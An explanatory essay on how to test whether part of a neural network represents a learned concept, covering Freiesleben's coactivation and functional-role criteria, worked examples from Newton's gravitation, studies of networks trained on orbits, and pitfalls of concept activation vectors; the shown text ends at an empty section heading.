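# How to tell whether a prediction model represents a learned concept: the tests of coactivation and functional role

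## The definition and the claim it was made to test

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into a prediction through many simple calculations. Engineers use an automatic procedure, rather than writing the calculations by hand, to adjust them on a large set of examples until the network predicts well. The finished network contains only unlabeled numbers, so researchers who want to know how it works often try to match parts of it with concepts people already have, such as "fur", "wheel" or "airplane".

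If a network recognises airplanes, does something in it stand for "airplane", and what would show this? *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, including airfield, hangar and runway. Its training photographs had labels for the scenes but not for the objects in them. Even so, one component, unit 150, came to respond much more strongly to airplanes than to other objects.

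The conclusion that unit 150 represents airplanes could be wrong in two ways. The unit may respond to something that correlates with airplanes. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, suggests that a network may have learned to detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. Or the unit may respond reliably to airplanes but have no effect on how the network classifies photographs. Bau and colleagues similarly ask whether a unit that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role.

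In December 2023 Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of machine learning now at LMU Munich, proposed a definition that includes a test for each worry. Roughly, a part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the concept is present and if interfering with the part disrupts the concept's role in the prediction. The definition comes from his paper "Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts", now chapter 13 of the open-access collection *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (Durán and Pozzi 2026).

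### Units, layers, activations and directions

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, which many authors call neurons. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer has produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function g. For a unit with two inputs, the formula in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) comes to:

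h = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b

a = g(h)

The number a is the unit's activation. A common choice for g leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2.0, the weights 1.0 and −0.2, and the bias 0.1, then the sum is 0.2, and so is the activation. If the second input rises to 4.0, the sum drops to −0.2 and the activation is zero. Weights and biases are the model's parameters and stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers also call an activation.

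Image networks usually contain convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of activations. The filter and its map together are usually called a channel, and "unit" includes channels as well. The scene network has 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 units.

Training sets the network's parameters. The network makes a prediction, and the training procedure compares it with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The procedure repeats these steps a very large number of times. For an image classifier, the right answer is a label supplied by a person.

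Language models need no such labels. They are trained to predict the next token in a text, and the right answer is the token that actually comes next. According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, tokens can be whole words or smaller pieces of words. The model estimates P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model gives a high probability to "sun" and very low ones to unrelated words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that the model starts out no better than chance and improves as its predictions are repeatedly compared with the actual next word. If the model acquires a concept of a planet or an orbit, it does so because the concept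 helps it predict, much like the scene network, which had labels for airfields but none for airplanes.

A network can represent a concept with a direction, which is a weighted combination of unit activations, as well as with a single unit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example with vectors of two numbers. The concept "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3], the concept "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], and the network encodes the sentence "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. If each number is the activation of one unit, the first unit is active for both concepts and so is a poor sign of "dogs". Multiplying the first activation by 1.8 and the second by −0.6, then adding the two, gives 3.78 for "dogs", 0 for "jump" and 3.78 for "dogs jump", so this direction picks out "dogs" cleanly, which neither unit does alone.

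Researchers now commonly study directions because many single units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual word for whatever part of a network carries a concept is "feature", but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that one researcher may use it to mean a single neuron and another to mean a direction. The paper attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

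### The definition in full

On Freiesleben's definition, a prediction model represents a learned concept in one of its parts if two conditions hold:

- **Coactivation.** The part is active together with instances of the concept.
- **Functional role.** Removing the part, or manipulating it, takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

The same part of the model has to meet both conditions. If one unit activates for airplanes and a different unit matters for recognising airfields, neither unit meets both.

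For Freiesleben, a part can be a variable, a parameter, a unit, a relation between such things, or a combination of them. A direction qualifies because it is a combination of units. The breadth is deliberate because the definition has to cover prediction models in general, including scientific theories written as equations, where a variable can stand for a quantity, as *m* stands for mass in Newton's theory of gravitation.

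He also notes that representation is usually approximate. A unit may respond to most airplanes but miss some, or occasionally respond to a large bird. Removing it may make airfields harder, but not impossible, to recognise. Such a unit can still represent airplanes to a degree, so a report on either test should normally state both whether the unit passes and to what degree.

The word "learned" also matters, because a model can represent a concept in one of its parts only if it has learned the concept. It might also learn a concept without keeping it in any part that researchers can single out. Showing that a network has learned "airplane" therefore takes different evidence from showing where in the network "airplane" is represented.

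### Two roles of a concept

The conditions come from Freiesleben's view that concepts have two roles. The abstractional role is to determine what the concept applies to. Someone who has the concept "airplane" can separate airliners and gliders from buses and birds. The functional role is what the concept lets its owner do. A person who can recognise airplanes can tell a runway from an ordinary straight road, or guess that a large shed with a plane in it is a hangar.

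The coactivation condition tests for the abstractional role, because a part that is active for airplanes, and much less active for other things, separates the two roughly as the concept does. The intervention condition tests for the functional role. If the network uses "airplane" to recognise airfields, and this part represents "airplane", then damaging the part should affect how the network recognises airfields.

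A "human concept" is one that people have and use. Neither role requires a mind or consciousness, so a network may have concepts, including some that people lack. Räz, whose article Freiesleben draws on, takes the similarly modest view that having a concept means having certain abilities. Räz also uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a concept's extension (all the things that fall under it) and its meaning. For a network, having the meaning includes representing some of the inferences that go with the concept, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. The abstractional role is close to extension, but the functional role differs from Räz's "meaning" because it concerns what the concept contributes to a task, which an experimenter can measure by observing how the predictions change.

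### Representation as in a scientific model

By "represent" Freiesleben means what people mean when they say that a map represents a city or that an equation represents the motion of a planet. He does not take up the long-standing philosophical argument about how a thought or a perception can be about something. For his use of the word he cites Duede (2023), who complains in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that talk of networks as "representations" conflates a functional sense with a relational one. Duede thinks networks do represent their targets in the relational sense, but as highly idealised models of them.

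Even this more modest sense is open to dispute. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) starts from the idea that a scientific representation lets people reason about the model and draw justified conclusions about the world. Modellers usually make this possible by specifying what each part of the model stands for. Nobody does this for the parameters of a general-purpose network, so Kieval argues that such networks fall short of scientific representation. In Kieval's view, experiments on a network's internals do not solve this problem. They can show that the network uses information about some feature of the world, but explaining the network in this way does not necessarily give anyone a usable model of the world. If Kieval is right, finding a unit that passes both of Freiesleben's tests shows how the network arrives at "airfield"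 without necessarily teaching us anything about airfields.

### Related criteria

Many researchers have required less than Freiesleben does. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that, in practice, researchers commonly take a neuron to represent a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. This criterion tests only coactivation, so unit 150 could satisfy it without affecting the network's output.

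Recent work on the insides of networks uses a stricter standard, which comes close to the two conditions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and that pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when manipulated. They write that such a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. Their general definition of a feature likewise requires its activation to be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. They are stricter than Freiesleben's wording on one point, since they want the neuron to stay close to zero when the concept is absent.

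Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, even if it has no description in human language. Freiesleben instead starts from sorting objects and performing tasks. The difference matters most for concepts that people do not share, because testing for coactivation requires instances of the concept, and a researcher can hardly collect instances of something nobody can recognise.

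*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three requirements from the philosopher Harding: information, use and misrepresentation. Freiesleben's definition has two criteria, and misrepresentation has no obvious counterpart in it.

### Three assumptions and a challenge

Freiesleben wrote the definition to examine the claim that networks must develop abstract human concepts to perform complex tasks, and that they store these concepts in individual units. He thinks the machine learning community has accepted this claim too readily. He identifies three assumptions in it and reaches a different conclusion about each.

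| Assumption | Freiesleben's verdict |
|---|---|
| Neural networks work well | Solid evidence in favour |
| They learn the concepts that humans learn | Mixed evidence: they may learn human and non-human concepts |
| They represent these concepts in single units | Questionable evidence, which on the whole points the other way |

Freiesleben has little doubt that networks work well, but his view on whether they use human concepts needs more explanation. A network that recognises sweaters could rely on the pleats, which people also notice, on a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or on a background colour that goes with sweaters only in one set of photographs. He thinks networks do all three. He points out that engineers regularly adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would hardly work if the network had learned only patterns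 peculiar to the first data set. He also cites images that researchers have altered too slightly for a person to notice, but that make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. A network with all and only human concepts would not make that mistake. He guesses that humans probably do not use most of the concepts that are useful for prediction alone.

Freiesleben is most sceptical about single units. Much of the evidence for the claim consists of images that maximise a unit's activation, or of network dissection, Bau and colleagues' method for matching units with labelled regions of images. He thinks neither shows what a unit does in the prediction, which the definition requires, and he is unconvinced by the experiments that have removed units. He adds that a few striking images are not enough to call a unit a concept, because people who expect to find human concepts in such images tend to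 find them.

He also sees a practical danger in this. Some methods that explain a network's decisions to its users already assume that units represent human concepts. If that assumption is false, the explanations will be false too, and users will have no way to notice.

Freiesleben acknowledges limits to this verdict. He looked mostly at networks that learn from labelled examples, and he expects more from networks that generate images or text, because producing a scene takes a richer set of concepts than classifying one. He also leaves open whether representing concepts in single units would even be desirable.

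He asks researchers for a claim that an experiment could refute. He will accept that a network represents human concepts if someone can show him that its individual units are active together with those concepts, and that removing those units destroys the concepts' role in the prediction. This challenge is about individual units, but the definition is broader. A direction, or a group of forty units acting together, would also represent "airplane" if it passed both tests, though it would not support the claim about single units.

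## Both tests applied to mass in Newton's theory of gravitation

Freiesleben illustrates his definition with Newton's theory of gravitation, a model with no neurons. He writes that the theory represents mass in the variable *m*, because a larger mass leads to a larger predicted pull on other bodies. Physicists know what every part of this model does, so anyone can run both tests on paper and see what the results mean before trying them on a network.

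Newton's law of gravitation is:

F = GMm / r²

Two bodies with masses M and m attract each other with the force F. The distance between their centres is r, and G is a constant of nature. To predict how a body will move, one also needs Newton's second law of motion, which gives its acceleration as the force on it divided by its mass:

a = F / m

### Changing and removing m

As an illustration, take a body just above the Earth's surface. The product GM is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s² for the Earth, and r is the Earth's radius, 6.371 × 10⁶ m. The two laws then give these predictions for a body of 1 kg and a body of 2 kg:

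| Prediction | m = 1 kg | m = 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the body | 9.82 N | 19.64 N |
| Acceleration of the body | 9.82 m/s² | 9.82 m/s² |
| Acceleration of the Earth towards the body | 1.64 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s² | 3.29 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s² |

Doubling m doubles the force and the Earth's minute acceleration towards the body. It doesn't change the body's own acceleration, because m appears in both the law of gravitation and the second law of motion and cancels: a = (GMm/r²)/m = GM/r². Someone who changed m and recorded only the body's acceleration would conclude that m has no role in the theory, but recording the force would show that it has one. A part therefore has a functional role only relative to some prediction, and a claim about that role should name the prediction. In Freiesleben's example, the pull on other bodies, m does not cancel.

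The result also depends on where one changes m. Suppose m becomes 2 kg in the law of gravitation but stays at 1 kg in the second law. The predicted force is then 19.64 N, and dividing it by 1 kg gives an acceleration of 19.64 m/s², twice the original value. Physicists call the m in the law of gravitation gravitational mass and the m in the second law inertial mass, and all bodies fall alike because the two are equal. A network could also hold a quantity in two places with opposite effects. Changing it in only one place would then show a large role, even though changing it in both might show none.

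There is also a choice of how to remove m. Setting it to zero makes the force zero and the acceleration 0/0, so the theory makes no prediction. Replacing both masses with their average, 1.5 kg, is less disruptive. The theory then predicts a force of 14.73 N on both the light and the heavy body, and it still predicts the right acceleration. The predicted force no longer depends on mass, and that dependence is what the functional role test checks for.

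The orbit of a light satellite depends on G and M only through their product GM, so doubling M and halving G leaves every such orbit the same. Doubling M alone changes the orbits in exactly the same way as doubling G alone, so both pass the functional role test with identical results. Comparing planets helps distinguish M from G, because M differs between the Earth and Jupiter and G does not, but it doesn't distinguish M from GM, which differs in the same proportion as M. To find G by itself, physicists measure the attraction between objects of known mass in a laboratory, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798. No test on satellite orbits can replace that experiment, so if a network predicts only such orbits, the tests cannot show whether one of its parts represents M or GM.

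### Coactivation for a quantity

An airplane is either in a photograph or not, so a researcher can compare a unit's activation in the two cases. This does not work for mass, because every body in Newton's theory has mass. For a quantity, coactivation has to mean that the value of the part of the model goes up and down with the quantity.

Researchers often use R² to measure how well the part predicts the quantity. It compares the errors in these predictions with the errors from always guessing the quantity's average. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. In Newton's theory, R² is trivially 1, because whoever uses the equation looks up or measures the mass and enters it as m.

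A trained network may store a quantity in a less convenient form, such as the logarithm of the mass, or mix two quantities across two variables. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a network that learned from the trajectories of an object moving under gravity. Two variables worked best, as a physicist would expect, since the distance r and the velocity dr/dt describe the object's state. However, the learned variables were linear combinations of distance and velocity. A researcher who checked each variable against distance alone could miss that the two together contain it.

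Covariation also requires that the quantity varies in the data, and that it varies separately from other quantities. If all the balls in a collection have the same mass, no part of the model can covary with their mass, so the test cannot be applied. If the balls differ in mass but are all made of iron, a part that tracks volume tracks mass equally well, so the test cannot distinguish the two.

### What makes m stand for mass

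The variable m passes both tests, but physicists would say it represents mass simply because that is what the letter means. Philosophers of science have tried to say more exactly what makes a model, or part of one, represent something in the world.

*Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (Chakravartty, 2009) sorts these theories into two groups. Informational theories explain representation by an objective relation between the model and its target, such as similarity or a shared structure. Functional theories explain it by what people do with the model, above all how they interpret it and draw inferences from it. Chakravartty thinks the two groups only appear to conflict. He uses "functional" for what people do with a model, not for a functional role in Freiesleben's sense.

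Simple similarity explains little about how m represents mass, since a number on paper is not much like a stone. In 2004 the philosopher Mauricio Suárez proposed an inferential account, which requires that a model point towards its target and that it allow competent, informed people to draw specific inferences about the target. By this standard m represents mass because a physicist can infer from "m = 2 kg" that a spring scale will show 19.64 N. Suárez meant the account to be deflationary, meaning that he did not look for a deeper relation underlying these conditions.

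Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, consider both the resemblance view and inferentialism inadequate. They defend an account called DEKI, which stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. In the calculation above, the user first lets the symbols denote particular things, such as the Earth and a certain stone. The model then exemplifies some of its properties, which means that it has them and draws attention to them. One such property is that the force doubles when m doubles. A key translates these properties into properties of the target, much as the scale of a map turns centimetres on paper into kilometres on the ground. Under the key used here, the number 2 means two kilograms and a point in the equations stands for the centre of an extended body. Finally, the user imputes the translated property to the target by claiming that the stone is pulled with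 19.64 N. The model represents the stone even if this claim is false.

In both accounts, someone has to use the model as a representation. Physicists fixed what m denotes before they tested any prediction, and they can measure a stone's mass with a balance, without using the law of gravitation. If a prediction fails, they question the measurement or the law rather than what m denotes.

In Newton's theory, m is already taken to denote mass, and the two tests show what role mass plays. Nobody specified what unit 150 of the scene network denotes. A researcher who calls it an airplane unit chooses that name after looking at its activations, and should drop it if the unit fails the tests. For the network, the test results must therefore also provide the reason for thinking that the unit denotes anything.

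Duede distinguishes between a relational and a functional conception of representation. In the relational sense, a representation is always of something else, as m represents the mass of a stone. In the functional sense, a representation is something that does a certain job inside the network. Engineers who call a layer's activations a representation of the input usually mean that later layers use them, whether or not they stand for anything outside the network. In Freiesleben's definition, the functional role test concerns the job inside the network, and coactivation is the evidence for a relation to the world.

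Duede's own conclusion is that networks represent their targets as highly idealised models. Sullivan (2023) makes a similar proposal in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, comparing the machine learning models used in science with toy models, which scientists simplify so drastically that they hardly resemble their targets. Sullivan argues that whatever explains the success of toy models can also explain the success of these networks. Both proposals concern whole networks, so someone could accept either and still not know what any single unit represents.

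According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), general-purpose networks come closer to satisfying inferential accounts of representation than richer accounts such as DEKI, but applying an inferential account to them risks making "inference from the model" an empty phrase. The article suggests that designers can narrow the gap between a unit and a symbol such as m by building constraints from a scientific theory into a network's architecture, which characterises the network indirectly. Researchers have built a network of this kind for gravitation.

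### A network with a mass for every body

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues tested whether a network could work out both the law of gravitation and the masses of the planets from observed motion. They used NASA's data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets, and all moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. The data covered 1980 to 2013 in 30-minute steps. They trained the network on the first 30 years and validated it on the last three.

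Their model is a graph network, in which each body is a node and a connection joins every pair of bodies, 465 pairs in all. Each body also has one adjustable number, which the training procedure sets along with the weights. The model predicts accelerations in four steps:

1. For each pair, a small neural network takes the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them, and produces a vector that plays the part of a force.
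2. The model gives the other body in the pair the same vector with the opposite sign, in accordance with Newton's third law.
3. It adds up all the vectors that act on a body.
4. It divides the sum by the body's own number, in accordance with the second law, and outputs the result as the acceleration.

The last step lets us read the adjustable number as a mass. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1 and gave the model no other masses. They had to set a scale because doubling all the numbers and all the forces would leave every acceleration unchanged. The model can therefore recover masses only relative to the Sun's, for much the same reason that satellite orbits yield GM but not M alone.

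After training, the numbers matched the known masses with a mean error of about 9.1% across all bodies and training runs from ten random starting points. This match is graded coactivation, measured across bodies. Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to the forces the small network had learned. The search tried over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. When they replaced the small network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the mean error fell to about 1.6%.

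The mass estimates were worst for bodies that barely disturb others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and small moons like Phoebe and Nereid. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between a body's gravitational influence and the error in its mass was −0.64, and it strengthened to −0.87 after the second fit. Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the cancellation in the table above. A body's mass drops out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on its neighbours. The researchers call the masses of bodies without noticeable influence "unidentifiable".

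Here the two conditions depend on each other. If the learned force is close to Newton's, changing the number for Venus both where the model computes the force and where it divides the force by mass would hardly alter any prediction. Because the number has almost no functional role, training barely constrained it, so it does not covary well with the real mass either. By contrast, an error in the Earth's number would alter the predicted motion of the Moon, so training can correct it.

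Lemos and colleagues did not change the numbers one by one in the trained model. They had less need to than someone studying an ordinary network, because the architecture already specifies how each number enters the prediction. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review, likewise describes such networks as inherently allowing the vectors exchanged between bodies to be read as forces. But this ease of interpretation comes from the designers. As with Newton's m, somebody decided beforehand what the adjustable number should stand for, and Lemos and colleagues stress that they got their result only because they built in the second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their result does not show that a network without these laws would develop a part that represents mass.

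### Orbits without the law of gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on 10 million simulated solar systems without giving it the masses as input. A foundation model is a network that engineers train on a large body of data so that they can adapt it to many tasks. This one was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 109 million parameters. Each solar system was written as a sequence of positions, and the network had to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word.

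The model predicted very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then asked whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, or whether it was more like Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits decades before Newton explained them.

Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. Here the task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network already worked with masses and distances, it should need only a few examples to learn the force. When they gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 varied systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its answers. They did this for five random samples, which they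 call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance.

The control was a simple method that was given the same task. It received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's answers in all five samples. The examples were therefore sufficient for a method that had the right quantities.

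The falling-body calculation suggests the objection that training could not have taught the network a planet's mass, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues left the small forces between planets out of the simulated solar systems, so a planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit. Two features of the study weaken this objection. First, in the experiment with the five formulas, the fine-tuning data included two of the true forces from each test orbit. Because the masses stay constant along an orbit, the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. Second, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move and their motion depends on both masses. Its formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was also wrong.

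Fine-tuning changes the weights of the whole network, so the method shows what the network learns easily from a few examples. It does not examine any particular part, so even if the network fails, some part of the original network may have covaried with force. Vafa and colleagues chose the method deliberately. They point out that many different descriptions of a situation may be readable from a network's activations, and that finding them there does not show which one the network uses.

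### Replies to the negative result

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning itself destroyed what it was supposed to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a quantity. They compared the results on 50 test sets from outside the range of the training data:

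| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to read from the units that had changed most, while mass stayed as readable as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas star masses varied in the original training data. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system but does not account for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars.

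The probe results are evidence of coactivation for force, so the network probably learned something like it. They are weaker evidence that the network learned Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe contains the term 1/r², but the mass of the star appears only in a remainder added to this term, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply it. Internò and colleagues also did not change the direction that the probe had found, so their results don't show whether the network uses it to predict orbits.

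*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the network treat each bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 between the true coordinates and the best linear estimate of them. They argue that without accurate positions the network could not compute distances, or the forces that depend on them.

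They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to the inputs, and varied how many past positions the network could use. The best R² they found anywhere in each network was:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short memory produces a Newtonian network, which computes forces, and a long memory produces a Keplerian one, which fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues it. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately. Accurate predictions of orbits therefore do not show that a network represents force, because a network can predict orbits at least as well using other quantities.

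The contrast is suggestive, but probes can read both kinds of quantity fairly well from both kinds of network, and Liu and colleagues did not intervene on what the probes found. Their experiment also cannot test whether a network represents mass. They set GM to 1 in every simulated system, so the sun's mass never varied and no part of the network could track it.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) did intervene on a network's activations. Their main example is a network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its present one. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network with an R² of 1.00. They took the activations for one state, replaced their component along the energy direction with the value from another state, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the energy, the prediction should have shifted in line with the difference in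 energy between the two states, but the correlation between the shift and that difference was −0.01.

Liao and Cao next trained a new output on the same, unchanged activations to give the pendulum's turning point, which depends on its energy. The same replacement now produced a correlation of 0.97. The contrast was smaller in a system with Newton's inverse-square force, where R² was 0.80 and the two correlations were −0.02 and 0.39. Energy thus has a role in one task and none that they could detect in the other, just as m affects the force on a falling body but not its acceleration. The high correlation for the turning point is unsurprising, since an output trained to report something equivalent to energy needs information about energy. The correlation near zero is more informative but not conclusive because, as Liao and Cao acknowledge, a network may hold several copies of a quantity, and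 overwriting one direction leaves the others intact.

Researchers can also train a network to represent a physical quantity. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits, and also trained some of them to make angular momentum readable from their activations. Angular momentum combines mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. The networks with this extra task forecast orbits better, even though the forecasts didn't use the angular momentum output, so the task must have changed something in the network that the forecasts depend on. But Christou and colleagues also found that improving such a readout does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. A readable quantity may therefore not be useful to the network, even when it was deliberately trained in.

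## Stating what is to be tested: the concept, its instances and the model part

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to choose the concept, the inputs that count as its instances, and the part of the model that may represent it. "Unit 150 represents airplanes" leaves much of this unspecified. An experiment could refute the more specific claim that unit 150 in the last convolutional layer is more active on photographs with an airplane than on photographs without one, including photographs of birds, buses and empty runways, and that removing the unit makes the network worse at recognising airfields and hangars but not kitchens or forests. Changing any part of this claim can make the unit fail a test it would otherwise have passed.

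### Predictions the concept should and should not affect

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) splits the claim that a model represents a concept into an input side and an output side. The input side is a function f(x), which equals 1 if the concept applies to the input x and 0 otherwise. The output side is a function g(x, v), which gives the output the model should produce for x if the concept had the value v.

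One of their examples is the "carry" in two-digit addition. Here f(x) is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9. In 27 + 64 they add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If the claim is true, forcing the carry to 0 inside the model should change the answer to 81, lowering the tens digit by one and leaving the last digit the same. An intervention that turned 91 into 37 would have a large effect but wouldn't support the claim.

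Few concepts come with such an exact rule. For "airplane", a researcher can at least list the scenes that should become harder to recognise when a unit is removed, and those that should not. Making the list before the experiment matters because damage to a network usually changes something. Suppose that removing a unit has only random effects, and that someone tests each of the 365 scene types at the usual 5% significance level. By chance, about 18 of them will appear to be affected, and it is easy to find one among 18 that seems related to airplanes.

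A researcher who claims that a model part represents a concept should also state beforehand which new objects the claim covers. Freiesleben mentions a child who can add positive numbers but gets lost when one of them is negative, and who has therefore learned addition only to a degree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a harder case, in which the task is to say whether the objects in one pair are related in the same way (same or different) as those in a second pair. A system might solve this for shapes and faces but fail when the second pair consists of arrows. Geiger and colleagues would then say that the part inside the system represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

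### Instances that share a second property

Researchers usually specify a concept by collecting examples. Räz (2022) objects in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* that these examples are only part of the concept's extension and do not fix its meaning. He connects this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at things does not settle what a word refers to. Freiesleben gives the example that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the data, a method meant to detect "basketball" may detect "orange" instead.

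He has a particular method in mind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, set out the steps:

1. Collect images that contain the concept and a second set of images for comparison, usually random ones.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations **a** of one layer.
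3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It finds weights **v** and a constant b such that **a** · **v** + b is positive for images with the concept and not positive for the others. The vector **v** is the concept activation vector, and it is a direction in the layer.
4. Take images of a class that the network predicts, such as fire engines. For each, compute how the output for that class changes if the activations move a tiny step along **v**. This is S = ∇h(**a**) · **v**, where h is the output for the class and ∇h lists how strongly it depends on each activation.
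5. Report the share of these images for which S is positive, and compare it with the shares for random vectors.

The classifier in step 3 typically reaches an accuracy of 80 to 95%. *TPCAV*, which adapts the method to genomics, treats successful classification as a sign that the layer has captured the concept. The basketball case shows how this can go wrong. Imagine a layer with two activations, one that tracks orange and one that tracks whatever is typical of basketballs:

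| Image | Activation for orange | Activation for basketballs | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange basketball | 1 | 1 | Examples |
| Grey car | 0 | 0 | Comparison |
| Blue basketball | 0 | 1 | Examples, added later |
| Orange traffic cone | 1 | 0 | Comparison, added later |

With the first two images alone, a classifier can succeed by using either activation or both. A standard one weights them equally, so **v** points along (1, 1). If the network recognises traffic cones only by their colour, ∇h for "traffic cone" is (1, 0). S is then 1 for every traffic cone, so by this test the concept "basketball" helps the network recognise traffic cones. Once the blue basketball and the traffic cone are in the data, the classifier learns (0, 1) and S is zero, so the test no longer gives this spurious result.

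Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled. A vector trained for one concept is entangled with another concept if images that contain the other concept also score higher along that vector. They built a set of synthetic images, *Elements*, in which they control the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position of every object, so that they know which properties go together. Position can also be a hidden second property. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left.

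The comparison images matter as much as the examples, because the vector represents whatever distinguishes the two sets. Nicolson and colleagues studied this in a network that classifies skin lesions. They found that the choice of comparison images could substantially change what a vector meant, and that entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable. For example, if the examples are moles with an irregular border and the comparison images are random photographs, the vector could represent skin, which also distinguishes the two sets. Moles with a smooth border would be a better comparison.

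The remedy is to include examples that have one property without the other. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) does something similar by always contrasting two named concepts, so that each vector represents the relation between them. Räz suggests synthetic data with labels for both the intermediate concepts and the classes.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares the vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape in three models that process both images and text. Vectors for objects with the same colour or the same shape were more alike than vectors for objects that shared neither, regardless of which colour or shape they shared. This suggests that the models encode colour and shape independently. The comparison was possible because colour and shape varied separately in the images. If every circle had been red, it could not have shown whether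 the models encode the two independently.

Contrasting examples can only separate properties that somebody has thought of. Some properties also cannot be fully separated, because anything that has one has the other. Every cat is an animal, so a "cat" vector that gives animals in general a higher score than furniture may be correct. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether related concepts are related as expected, rather than requiring them to be independent.

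A method that chooses a concept from a fixed list of labels will miss the right concept if it is not on the list. If the labels include "airplane" but not "shiny tube", the method cannot return "shiny tube", however well it would fit. Räz compares this problem to the "bad lot" argument from philosophy, which says that the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one is not on it.

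### Units, directions and features

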